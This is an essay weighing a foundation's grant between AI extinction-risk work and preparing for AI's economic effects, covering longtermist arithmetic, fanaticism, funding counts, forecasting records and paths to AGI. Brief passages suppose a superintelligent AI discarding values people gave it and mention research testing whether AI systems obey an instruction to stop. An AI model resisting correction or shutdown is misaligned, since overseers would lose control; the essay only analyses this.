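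Suppose the foundation's $20 million lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million. The result would depend on whom the foundation counts:

| People counted | Number | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive today | 8 billion | 8,000 | $2,500 |
| Future, Greaves and colleagues | 10^14 | 100 million | 20 cents |
| Future, Greaves and MacAskill | 10^15 | 1 billion | 2 cents |
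| Future, Greaves and Tarsney | 10^16 | 10 billion | 0.2 cents |

One example Thornley reports shows how much the estimated benefit of reducing extinction risk depends on counting future people. Spending $250 billion on stronger healthcare systems might lower the risk of extinction over the next century by 1 in 2.2 million. If we count 10^24 future people, each $100 would save about 200 million lives in expectation. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the same spending would save about 3,600 lives at $69 million each, and US agencies would reject it unless it had other benefits.

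The argument also depends on the premise about timing. If welfare lost 1 percent of its importance with each year of delay, everything after the next century would make up at most 37 percent of the total, however long humanity lasted. Greaves and MacAskill reply that hardly any moral philosophers would defend such a discount. Economists may discount future money because people will probably be richer by then, but that isn't a reason to care less about their pain.

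In 2003, Bostrom considered the view, held by some people, that we should make lives go well but have no duty to create more of them. On this view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people then alive, a loss he placed in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would be "very important but not completely dominating". He added that if people alive today might live for an extremely long time, they would have a reason to want technology to advance quickly, even at some risk.

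Greaves and colleagues reply that the long run should still come first on this view, because AI systems with the wrong values could make future lives bad, no matter who lives them. This supports work on what AI systems value, but not all work to prevent extinction. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other interventions rival existential risk reduction, even for someone who fully accepts longtermism.

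The argument is also about where the next dollar should go, so it can't justify unlimited spending. Greaves and Tarsney point out that it would still be sound even if the best opportunities ran out once the world had spent 2 percent of its output on them.

### A likely catastrophe and a tiny chance of preventing it

Suppose the foundation gives a radical future a 25 percent chance by 2050, and thinks one in ten such futures ends in extinction. The risk of extinction is then 2.5 percent. If the programme lowers that risk to 2.4999 percent, the reduction is 0.0001 percentage points, or one in a million.

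The 2.5 percent is higher than many risks that people insure against, so critics are wrong to dismiss the whole argument as a bet on a tiny probability. Supporters are also wrong to cite a high risk of extinction as evidence that their programme would help, because the foundation has no reason to spend anything on a risk that nobody can change, even if that risk is 50 percent.

Evidence that AI will stay under control is relevant to the 2.5 percent figure. It also suggests a limit on what the programme can achieve, since the programme can't remove more risk than exists. Doubts about whether the research will work, or whether AI companies will use it, are relevant to the one-in-a-million figure.

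Another probability is the chance that the future is very large. *Strong longtermism is simply correct*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a 1 in 10^16 chance that 10^56 people will live is enough to make the expected number 10^40. A reader can reject that step as too speculative and still accept Greaves and colleagues' figure of 10^14, which relies on a 0.1 percent chance that humanity lasts.

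### The charge of fanaticism

Someone who accepts fanaticism would give up any certain benefit for even a tiny chance of a large enough one. Greaves and MacAskill consider the charge of fanaticism among the most pressing objections to their view. In Thornley's example, a funder spends $1 billion for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe, when the same money would almost certainly help many people now.

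The objection applies mainly to the chance that a single programme changes the outcome, and it is harder to defend when many funders act together. If a thousand programmes each lowered the risk by one in a million, together they would lower it by about one in a thousand, which few people would call negligible. Someone who supports the whole effort but rejects every programme in it has to explain where the benefit comes from.

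The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe a paradox that makes fanaticism difficult to avoid. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of good life. She can exchange it for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years, which seems an excellent deal. She can then cut her chance by another 0.1 percent in return for a hundred years, and so on. After 10,000 exchanges, she has about a 1-in-22,000 chance of an unimaginably long life, so she will almost certainly die today.

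If she accepts every exchange, she is reckless. If she stops somewhere, she turns down ten times as much life to avoid a barely noticeable extra risk. She could also say that each exchange improves her position but the last ticket is worse than the first, which makes "better than" intransitive. Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism on similar grounds, arguing that people who reject it must let some minute difference in probability outweigh any gain, however large.

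These arguments show that ignoring small probabilities has drawbacks, but any particular estimate of a small probability could still be wrong. The foundation could accept expected-value reasoning in principle and still doubt that its grant would lower the risk by one in a million.

### When the expected loss is infinite

The economist Martin Weitzman raised a related problem in 2009 while writing about climate change. His "dismal theorem" concerns losses whose size grows faster than their probability falls.

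In Jones's model, as in many others, a loss of welfare grows about tenfold each time income falls to a tenth of its previous level. Suppose the chance of income falling to a tenth is 1 in 1,000, to a hundredth 1 in 10,000, and so on:

- Income falls to a tenth: 10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01
- Income falls to a hundredth: 100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01
- Income falls to a thousandth: 1,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.01

Every further step adds another 0.01, so the expected loss is infinite and society should give up almost anything to avoid it. Starting with a much smaller probability wouldn't change this, because the sum would still be infinite.

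William Nordhaus answered that the theorem holds only under special conditions, in which extreme outcomes stay likely enough as they get worse and the loss grows without limit. People's behaviour suggests that the loss does have a limit. They cross busy roads and take dangerous jobs for modest benefits, so they don't treat even death as infinitely bad. If nothing can be worse than income falling to a thousandth of its current level, the sum stops growing at 0.03.

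Jones's model gives a finite answer because it sets such a limit by valuing a life at $10 million. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for humanity would often prefer not to develop AI that can do all valuable work if some risk of extinction remained. Assuming that people's welfare can rise without limit can reverse this advice, because the chance of unlimited gains can then outweigh the risk of extinction. A funder who relies on infinite values could therefore justify either stopping AI or speeding up its development.

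### How long a rescue would last

The figure of 10^16 future lives assumes that humanity survives for a very long time after this century. The philosopher David Thorstad has pointed out that preventing one catastrophe doesn't prevent the next. If every later century has the same risk, r, humanity can expect to last about 1 ÷ r centuries. With 10 billion people in each, lowering this century's risk by one in a million has these results:

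| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries | Future lives | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10^11 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 10^12 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10^14 | 100 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 10^16 | 10 billion |

Pessimism about the whole future therefore weakens the long-run case. Someone who expects every century to be as dangerous as this one should value preventing a catastrophe now much less than someone who expects the danger to pass.

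Longtermists usually reply that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which technology has become dangerous but people haven't yet learned to control it. If the risk later falls to almost zero, surviving this century is worth nearly the whole future. The foundation doesn't have to be sure of this, because even a 1 percent chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century would give 10^14 expected lives. But most of the value would then come from a possibility that the foundation thinks unlikely, and nobody has evidence of a species staying that safe for a million centuries.

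Christian Tarsney, Greaves's co-author, has examined how later events could erase the difference we make, even if humanity survives. If this had a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, the effect would last 1,000 years on average. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save about 100,000 lives instead of billions. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism may still hold but could depend on small probabilities of vast futures.

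The fading of effects over time matters less for preventing extinction than for most other goals. Greaves and colleagues compare extinction to a golf ball that falls into a hole on a windy green and stays there. By contrast, a parliament can repeal an AI law within a few years. A foundation that relies on the long-run argument should therefore be more sceptical of programmes whose effects depend on later governments.

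### Not knowing whether an action helps

Almost any action could affect the far future. Thorstad and Mogensen observe in *Heuristics for clueless agents* that whether you sleep in today changes whom you meet, and so has countless later effects on others. If these effects are as likely to be good as bad, they cancel out in expectation and you can ignore them.

Hilary Greaves has argued that some cases are harder because we have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects but no way to weigh them. Research that makes AI systems more reliable might prevent a loss of control, but it might also lead companies to use powerful systems sooner and in more dangerous settings. This objection is about whether the programme's one-in-a-million change in risk is a reduction or an increase.

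Thornley reports that Greaves and MacAskill considered five versions of the objection and thought that none defeated their argument. They also suggest that if the foundation can't tell which programmes help, it can pay for research to find out, or save the money until it knows more. This works only if research can settle the matter in time, which is uncertain if AI is changing quickly.

The economic programme has this problem too. Generous help for displaced workers could ease political tensions, or it could remove the public pressure that would have slowed dangerous AI. But the programme's main benefits would arrive within a few years, and researchers could check them then.

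### Estimates too large to believe

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that a very large and very uncertain estimate should hardly change what a funder believes.

Suppose the foundation knows from experience that programmes do about 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. An adviser estimates that a new one does 1,000 units, but the standard error of the estimate is also 1,000. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the weight on the adviser's estimate is:

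1² ÷ (1² + 1,000²) ≈ 1 in a million

The foundation's new expectation is 1 + 999 × (1 in a million), or about 1.001. A funder who took the estimate at face value would expect nearly a thousand times too much. The correction applies to the programme's estimated effect and doesn't depend on any dislike of tiny probabilities.

The result depends on assuming a bell curve, which makes a true value of 1,000 practically impossible. Real projects may vary much more. The eradication of smallpox, for example, did far more good than an ordinary health project. Suppose instead that the distribution is fat-tailed, with one programme in 1,000 doing 1,000 units of good and the rest doing 1 each. The foundation would then expect about 2 units from a programme before hearing from its adviser.

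| What the foundation believed beforehand | After an estimate of 1,000, error 1,000 | After an estimate of 1,000, error 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around 1 | 1.001 | 1.016 |
| One programme in 1,000 is worth 1,000 | 2.6 | 746 |

With a fat-tailed distribution, the vague estimate still raises the expectation only from 2 to 2.6, but an estimate four times as precise raises it to 746. With a bell curve, the same gain in precision would barely change the expectation. Better evidence about a few promising programmes can therefore be very valuable if programmes differ as much as longtermists think. Estimates of how $20 million affects the risk of extinction are closer to the vague estimate, because nobody can observe how often a programme has prevented extinction.

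### What moderate change puts at stake

The moderate path also has large stakes, though people rarely express them in the same units. In a US economy of today's size, the extra output in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario would be worth about $2.4 trillion a year, so bad policy that lost a tenth of that gain would cost $240 billion a year.

How the country shares the gain could matter more than its size. In the variant where capital is scarce, workers lose about $1.2 trillion a year and owners of capital gain about $3.3 trillion, so the country is better off in dollars. But in Jones's spending model, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone who consumes half as much. If owners of capital consume twice as much as workers, their gain is worth only as much as about $800 billion would be to workers. That is less than the workers lose, so by this measure the country as a whole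 is worse off.

Inequality doesn't have to cause this kind of harm. In an interview that McDowell (2026) introduces, Jones notes that Steve Jobs became very rich while everyone else got iPhones, and that cures for cancer and heart disease would help poor people even if the owners of AI companies gained most. Jones is more worried about workers who lose the job they do best and have to take their second-best one.

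The economists Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated that American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs while unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over the following decades. The substantial scenario has about 4 million fewer cognitive jobs in 2030 than in mid-2026. If each of those jobs meant laying off a worker who earned $70,000 a year, the total loss at that rate would be about $400 billion.

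Layoffs also shorten lives. Daniel Sullivan and von Wachter followed men in Pennsylvania who had lost long-held jobs, and their results imply that a man laid off at 40 loses 1 to 1.5 years of life. For 4 million people, that would be 4 to 6 million years. Both totals are probably too high, because some of the jobs would disappear when people retired, and younger workers may recover better.

The political stakes are harder to estimate. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch found that 15 years after a populist leader takes office, income per person is about 10 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. If badly managed job losses raised the chance of a populist government by 5 percentage points, the expected cost to the United States after 15 years would be 0.5 percent of output, or about $145 billion a year. The 5 points are a guess, and the estimate leaves out lost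 rights, political violence and any effect on later catastrophes.

| US stakes on the moderate path | Rough size |
|---|---|
| Extra output in the substantial scenario | $2.4 trillion a year |
| Income that workers lose if capital is scarce | $1.2 trillion a year |
| Lifetime earnings lost through layoffs | Up to $400 billion in total |
| Years of life lost through layoffs | Up to 4–6 million in total |
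| Expected cost of a populist government | $145 billion a year, after 15 years |

Both programmes can be compared in years of life saved. If extinction cost each of 8 billion people 40 years, lowering its risk by one in a million would save 320,000 years of life. To match this through health alone, the economic programme would have to spare between 210,000 and 320,000 workers the harm of a layoff, which would be hard to do with $20 million. But if the money spent on extinction lowered the risk by only 2 in a billion, as Jones's baseline implies, sparing fewer than 800 workers would be enough.

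Counting future generations greatly changes this comparison. With 10^16 future lives, cutting extinction risk by even 2 in a billion would save about 20 million of them, more than any plausible retraining scheme could. But if every later century carried a 1 percent risk of extinction, the same reduction would save only about 2,000 lives. The economic programme could match that by sparing 100,000 to 200,000 workers from job loss, or fewer if it also protected their incomes.

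## Counting who already works on each and what more work could achieve

How much good our foundation's $20 million would do depends on how large the stakes are, how neglected the problem is (how little effort it already gets), and how tractable it is (how much extra effort improves the outcome). A problem with thousands of well-funded researchers, for example, may gain little from one more grant.

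Supporters of the economic programme claim that few people have analysed moderate change carefully. To test this, we need to count work on existing AI, moderate change still to come, and radical futures separately. A study of how last year's chatbots affected call centres and a forecast of tax revenue in 2032 both belong to the economics of AI, but only the forecast is about change still to come.

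### People and money in AI safety

Most organised work on radical futures belongs to AI safety, the field that tries to stop AI systems from causing large-scale harm. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked in it full time in September 2025, 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. The same author estimated 400 for 2022.

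The author listed 119 organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an intuitive guess for each. The count leaves out company researchers who work on safety only some of the time, and it included one group twice. A commenter noticed that the new version had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true number of technical researchers might be 50 to 100 percent higher. The author replied that the rise came partly from the new version's assumption that every organisation always had its present staff. Even if the number were 100 percent higher, there would be only about 1,200 technical researchers.

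Comparisons with other fields don't show whether this number of people is enough. Another commenter pointed to nearly 700,000 green jobs in Britain. The author replied that the number of people needed varies widely, from about 400,000 for the Apollo programme to one for the law of gravitation.

Money is easier to count. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, itself a grantmaking platform, lists what 13 funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026.

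| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven others | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

These totals count some money twice because funders also give to each other. The 2026 figures are mostly plans. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. By 1 November, the two funds behind its 2025 figure had published only about $287 million of grants for 2026, although their database omits at least one grant of $160 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, hasn't published a list of its AI grants. Its programme also covers cyberattacks and AI's effects on young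 people, which are present-day problems. The table leaves out what governments and AI companies spend on safety themselves, which would raise the totals.

Money is growing faster than the workforce, even if the funders fall well short of their plans. The headcount had been rising by 21 percent a year in technical work and about 30 percent in the rest. At those rates, the field's workforce would grow by about a quarter in a year when its funders planned to triple their giving. Coefficient Giving is now advertising for founders of new safety organisations and offering them from $200,000 to more than $200 million, which suggests that it is shorter of projects than of money.

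Small applicants have a different experience. One new fund, grantmaking.ai, had $1 million and supported 33 of the 581 applications it received. Many of the others may have been weak, but our foundation could easily find out by asking the reviewers which rejected proposals they would have funded with more money.

Much more money may be coming. According to the technology site TNW, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If they gave away a tenth each year, that would be $37 billion, or 20 times the 2026 total in the table, so a twentieth of it would double the funding for AI safety. But the value of these assets depends on what investors think AI companies are worth, so it could fall quickly.

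### What economists choose to study

A similar headcount for economics would be hard to make, because a professor or central banker can start studying AI without a grant or a new job. Papers and conference programmes give a rough idea of how many do.

In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US network of academic economists, held a conference at Stanford on transformative AI. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that Brynjolfsson asked the conference authors to assume that something like a "country of geniuses in a data center" already existed, and to work out what would follow in their own areas.

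Tom Cunningham, who wrote about the workshops held that month, judged that roughly half the papers in the resulting volume dealt with existing AI capabilities. Participants defended their reluctance to discuss hypothetical AI. Their reluctance is understandable, since only existing AI produces data.

The editors' summaries of the sixteen papers roughly support his figure. Five would need little change if AI stopped improving tomorrow. One of these finds that 7.2 million US workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. Three more, on market power and on AI agents that trade with each other, depend on AI that is better than today's but not necessarily at genius level. The other eight follow the assignment and cover topics such as wages after full automation.

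The Bank of England held its own conference in June 2026. Its programme, *Transformative artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), lists 23 talks, but only Korinek's keynote has transformative AI in its title. Judging by their titles, about ten of the others measure the use or effects of existing AI, five are about future questions, such as how interest rates should respond to an AI boom, and seven are about forecasting tools for central banks.

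| | AI as it exists | Moderate change still to come | Radical futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | No reliable count | No reliable count | About 1,100 in AI safety, though many work on present systems |
| NBER papers, from the editors' summaries | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Bank of England talks, by title | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Grants in 2025 | No total | No total | $566 million from 13 funders, partly for present systems |

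Both conferences were advertised as being about transformative AI, so economists' ordinary work probably contains even less about radical futures. At both, moderate future change received less attention than existing AI. Supporters of the economic programme can fairly call this a gap, but the papers on existing AI and on radical futures can help to fill it. Anyone forecasting who will lose income in 2030 could sensibly start from the 7.2 million workers who are vulnerable today.

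Economists had produced few forecasts of radical change either. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, a draft on his website, Cunningham (2025) complained that many people predict what AI will be able to do but few predict how this will affect wages, land prices or incomes in different countries. He knew of only two concrete economic forecasts for AGI. One cheap remedy would be to pay graduate students to write explicit five-page forecasts, with prizes for the most convincing. At $10,000 each, 24 forecasts would cost $240,000. Some would be poor, but economists could at least see which assumptions they disagreed about.

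### Becker's call to economists

In *Economists, mobilize*, Joel Becker, Cunningham's colleague at METR, urges economists to switch to what he considers the most important questions: how soon AI will sharply speed up AI research, how soon something like superintelligence would follow, and what governments should do about both. He considers studies of earlier AI systems "very much not first-order". In a footnote, he adds that labour and diffusion matter mainly where they affect the enormous productive capacity that AI companies may soon have.

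Becker begins with Cunningham's argument that economists should treat AI as urgently as a world war or Covid-19 if there is more than a 10 percent chance that it will surpass people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years. Most people would agree that a 10 percent chance of such a shock deserves a large response. But the argument doesn't show that answers about jobs and taxes should come second, because there could still be up to a 90 percent chance of a decade in which governments mainly need those answers.

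Becker's argument that the field is neglected is more convincing. He says that METR has to leave some of the most basic questions unanswered, and that the field is shallow enough that an economist new to it can quickly do frontier work. He also thinks that much of METR's own research falls "embarrassingly short" of what the subject needs. Becker has an interest in recruiting economists, but his criticism of METR's research makes his account more credible, because people who are recruiting rarely criticize their own work.

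The studies Becker asks for would be familiar to a labour economist. They include randomised trials of AI on real technical work, surveys that track technical workers' productivity over time, and contests in which experts judge AI and people on the same open-ended tasks. An economist who ran a trial among both AI researchers and ordinary programmers would learn something about both the speed of AI research and the future of programming jobs. Our foundation could therefore pay for some of these studies from either programme's budget.

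### What changed in 2026

Economists paid far more attention to AI in 2026. On 13 July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, called for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham organised the statement, which two days later had almost 2,000 signatories, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026).

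The four-sentence statement says that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster (quoted in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026). This sounds more like a radical future than a moderate one, but the risk it names, large-scale job displacement, could arise in either. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* points out that the statement proposes no specific policies.

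People with very different expectations could therefore sign it. Acemoglu did, although he had forecast a productivity gain of less than 1 percent over ten years. He said he wanted to redirect AI to benefit workers, which someone can want without expecting another Industrial Revolution. The signatures are good evidence that leading economists now take the subject seriously, but poor evidence of how many are working on it, because signing doesn't require the years of work that a study does.

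New research units are a better sign. In June 2026, Britain set up an AI Economics Institute under its treasury and its technology ministry. *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (UK government, 2026) lists its two main tasks as gathering evidence on productivity, jobs and growth, and building scenarios that connect AI's possible development to the whole economy. The Nobel-winning economist Simon Johnson chairs it, and more than 20 large companies, including BT and Accenture, have agreed to share data on how they use AI. The government has announced neither a budget nor a staff size, so a funder can't yet tell how much of the gap the institute will fill.

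The US Federal Reserve's task force on productivity and jobs must report by the end of 2026, according to the consultancy Enterprise DNA (2026). Other central banks are also paying more attention to AI. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026), their economics departments rated AI's impact on their work at three out of five on average, nearly 50 percent higher than in 2023 and 2024. That figure may partly reflect economists using AI to write code.

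AI companies have hired economists too, among them Imas, Jones and Korinek. Companies have usage data that universities lack, but they can also decide what to release. An independent foundation could pay for economists who have no employer's product to defend, which more company money could not do.

### Neglected or badly studied

By late 2026, economists had begun to study moderate change, and governments, central banks and AI companies all had people working on it. Yet the answers a finance minister would need were still missing. *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), the prospectus for the UK government's institute, acknowledges that evidence of AI's effects on firms or the whole economy remains limited, and that economists don't yet understand well how workers and firms adjust.

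Poor data explain part of the problem. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a Wall Street Journal survey in which prominent economists split almost evenly on whether AI was already reducing employment. Employers blamed AI for about 40 percent of layoffs in May 2026, compared with 4.5 percent in all of 2025, but the economist Jason Furman thought the overall effect on jobs was "small to zero". Imas suspected that some employers were blaming AI to look up to date. A hundred more economists with the same figures would probably split in much the same way. A survey that followed the dismissed workers and checked whether their employers had automated their tasks could help settle the question.

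Professional incentives are also part of the problem. The NBER volume contains frameworks for policy but no recommendations, because NBER rules prohibit them. Academic journals favour questions that past data can answer. So economists have little professional incentive to study what a tax rate should be if the labour share falls by four points, although plenty of them could.

For our foundation, this makes what a grant funds more important than its size. Our $20 million comes to $4 million a year, about a fifth of 1 percent of what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. In economics, the same $4 million could pay for 20 researchers at $200,000 each, which might make a noticeable team on taxes or retraining. But if they wrote more studies of how existing AI affects programmers, they would join the best-staffed part of the field.

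Low funding is only a rough guide to how much good an extra dollar would do. Returns usually fall as funding grows, but they start from different levels in different fields. AI safety could have 100 times the funding of research on retraining and still be the better use of money if a safety grant did more than 100 times as much good as a retraining grant at the same level of funding.

### How much anyone can change a strange future

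James Özden, commenting as JamesÖz, had replied to Dickens that advocates have most influence in less strange futures. He gave two reasons why a campaign to make AI care about animals might have no effect. A superintelligent system might notice that a pressure group had altered its values and discard those values. Or it might work out that factory farming is cruel and inefficient, and the animals would have been saved without the campaign. If people had uploaded themselves to computers and spread across the universe, he saw no predictable way for today's advocacy to help animals.

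Dickens rejected the idea that an AI would discard its altered values. If someone retrains an AI to want to make paperclips, it will judge every option by how many paperclips result. Going back to the values its designers intended would mean fewer paperclips, so it has no reason to change. On the other point, he replied that if a well-designed AI would care about animals anyway, animal advocates should try to make a well-designed AI more likely. He favoured campaigning for a pause in AI development, which uses skills advocates already have, though he wasn't very confident about it.

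But Dickens also thinks it's nearly impossible to say what strategies animal activists should follow after AGI arrives, because AGI would be the better strategist. Similarly, someone who could predict Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would be good enough to beat him. Dickens conceded some merit in the view that AI is too unpredictable to plan for and that advocates should therefore choose work that looks good in the near term. The commenter titotal had pressed this point, objecting that Dickens's future contains every technology anyone has ever proposed. Dickens answered that the same doubt applies to confident predictions that AI will make cultivated meat cheap.

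The middle estimate of the chance of a radical future by 2050 is 25 percent. At those odds, the radical-futures programme has to do three times as much good if that future arrives as the economic programme does if it doesn't, to match it in expected value. It can't do that much good if Özden is right about strange worlds.

The objection is much stronger against some work than other work. An animal charity that plans for farm policy after AGI has to influence a world it can't picture. A researcher who tests whether an AI system obeys an instruction to stop is trying to change what a company builds this year or next, while ordinary managers still make the decisions. We can check whether the company adopted the test but not whether the test will still work on a far more capable system, so some of Özden's doubt remains even here. The foundation should therefore ask each applicant when and through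 whom the work would have its effect, and be more doubtful the later that effect would come.

### The record of long-range forecasts

Planning for radical futures would be easier if people had a good record of predicting distant events. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reviewed past attempts to forecast ten or more years ahead and found surprisingly little evidence about whether long-range forecasting works. Many forecasts were too vague to judge later. Forecasters had rarely given probabilities, and there was usually no simple benchmark, such as assuming that a trend would continue, to show whether their forecasts had been difficult.

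Holden Karnofsky later commissioned a team to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, whose case for taking radical futures seriously depends on long-range forecasts, concluded that the writers' record seemed fine. They had made many mistakes but had been right often enough that nobody could dismiss all such forecasting as hopeless.

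The programmer Dan Luu disagreed. He scored a different group of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found that most of their predictions had failed. He also thought Karnofsky's scorers had been too generous. Scores for vague predictions depend heavily on how strictly the judge reads them, the problem Muehlhauser had described. A sample of famous futurists may also make forecasting look easier than it is, because people remember them partly for the predictions that came true.

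None of these people had today's data on AI progress, and 2030 is much easier to forecast than 2060. Their weak record still gives a funder reason to prefer work that doesn't depend on an exact forecast. A reliable way to shut down an AI system would be useful whether dangerous systems arrived in 2029 or 2045, but a detailed plan for taxing digital minds would be useful only if several uncertain predictions all came true. The same applies to the economic programme. A faster way to pay unemployment benefit would help in many kinds of recession, while a retraining scheme for paralegals depends on correctly predicting which jobs will go.

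### Whether attention is a fixed sum

Critics such as AlgorithmWatch worry that stories about human extinction make people care less about the harm AI does now, because public attention is limited. If they are right, publicity for the radical-futures programme would weaken support for the economic one.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They randomly assigned 10,800 participants in total to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described immediate harms such as bias, or stressed AI's benefits. Participants then said how worried they were about various dangers.

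Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk, whichever headlines they read. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, and the samples were large enough that a big distraction effect would probably have shown up.

The experiments measured what people felt shortly after reading a few headlines, and years of coverage could have different effects. Newspaper editors and ministers also have limited space and time for AI, so they still have to choose which AI issues to prioritize. Concern about future unemployment may also respond differently from concern about immediate harms such as bias.

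The actions of governments and funders offer some weak evidence against crowding out. Britain modelled its AI Economics Institute on its AI Security Institute, which it had founded to study dangerous AI capabilities. The OpenAI Foundation regards AI's economic effects as part of its work on making society resilient to AI, but is now developing a separate programme for them because the transition may be so large. In both cases, an organisation that already worked on AI's dangers made it easier to start work on jobs and growth. Researchers' time may be scarcer than money, since an economist who understands both AI and taxation has to choose which papers to write.

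## Asking whether early economic change alters later outcomes

Economic change could also affect how well the world handles AI's dangers. Suppose a government compensates people who lose their jobs in 2030 and keeps their trust. If it needs voters to accept strict and costly limits on AI in 2035, they will be more likely to believe what it tells them. Another government might mishandle the same layoffs and reach 2035 with angry voters, large debts and a few AI companies richer than the state. If moderate change comes first, it partly determines who has power, money and public trust when radical change arrives. Preparing for moderate change might then also help prepare for radical futures.

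Five years of moderate economic change would include a national election in nearly every democracy, but might not be long enough to build a new tax system and win people's confidence in it.

### Three paths to AGI

In its December 2025 essay, the research group Forethought compares three hypothetical paths. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI changes little until a breakthrough starts rapid self-improvement, and people suddenly face superintelligent agents. In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents first take on increasingly large tasks in many industries. People learn to manage the agents by trial and error, research speeds up, and some owners become trillionaires while many workers lose their jobs. On the "epistemics first" path, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and reach agreements before it can do large tasks alone.

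| Path | The world when AGI arrives | Work that looks useful now |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | Much like today's, with similar institutions | Preparing to automate safety research and to slow AI down by agreement |
| Turbocharged economy | AI is a major political issue, new groups may hold power, and governments may struggle to keep up | Writing rules for AI agents, protecting governments from takeover |
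| Epistemics first | People with the right tools understand their situation far better than anyone can today | Testing which tools are trustworthy, planning for ambitious cooperation |

On the silent path, our foundation's economic programme would have little to do before AGI arrived. In a turbocharged economy, the two programmes would overlap. For example, a law on who pays when an AI agent signs a ruinous contract would help ordinary businesses and make someone accountable for what AI agents do. Neither of the foundation's two proposals covers the tools that matter on the epistemics-first path, so if the foundation expected that path, it would have to look for a third applicant.

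Forethought thinks people may be able to change the order of events as well as predict it. The silent path seems unusually dangerous, so developers could try to speed up tools for forecasting, negotiation and safety research so that they arrive before superintelligence. But the same models may power both the tools and superintelligence. A popular negotiation tool would also earn money for an AI company, which could spend it on the research that leads to an intelligence explosion.

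The essay also claims that many people who plan for AI consider only the most rapid and decisive transformations, while others dismiss rapid change entirely. It doesn't estimate how many people are in either group, and the economics conferences described earlier only partly support the claim. Half the papers at the NBER conference dealt with radical futures, but the Bank of England conference barely covered them.

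### Betting on the silent path

Preparing mainly for a silent explosion is the bet on AGI described at the start. It assumes that AGI will arrive before weaker AI changes much, and that people who already worry about AI have unusual leverage. On this path, the stakes would be extreme, but the world would still look familiar and few others would be paying attention.

Forethought answers the argument about speed in three ways. Existing AI seems close to what some important changes require. Technology rarely advances in large jumps, so systems that fall just short of AGI should be able to do a great deal. People can also adopt a technology quickly once it is good enough. The newsletter version, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, adds that about a billion people were using chatbots every week three years after ChatGPT's launch. Smartphones, navigation apps and machine translation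 each went from rare to common in less than a decade. Some tools can benefit many people without having many users, as satellite data does by improving everyone's weather forecasts.

These answers show that weaker AI could change the world before AGI, but AGI may arrive too soon for that to happen. Even smartphones, which spread quickly, took a decade, and that would be too long for someone who expects AGI in 2029. Wide use of AI also doesn't mean it has transformed the economy, since most executives still saw no effect from it at their own firms.

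Forethought accepts that safety work would have outsized influence on the silent path because few others would be doing it. It replies that other paths offer leverage too, and that the measures people propose for a silent explosion often seem underwhelming. It calls this a subjective judgement, so the reply won't persuade a funder who has seen better proposals. Events in 2026 provide a stronger reply to the leverage argument, which assumes that few others are paying attention. Although AI's economic effects may still have been small, funders planned to give much more to AI safety, and economists and governments had begun to treat AI as urgent.

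### Which work can wait

If people will face several changes in turn, a funder also has to decide which problems to leave to later funders. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord asked when a given amount of work does most to reduce existential risk. His main reason for waiting, which he calls nearsightedness, is that people know better what to work on when the danger is closer. Someone might spend ten years on making self-improving AI safer, then learn that regulation mattered more or that AI companies would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

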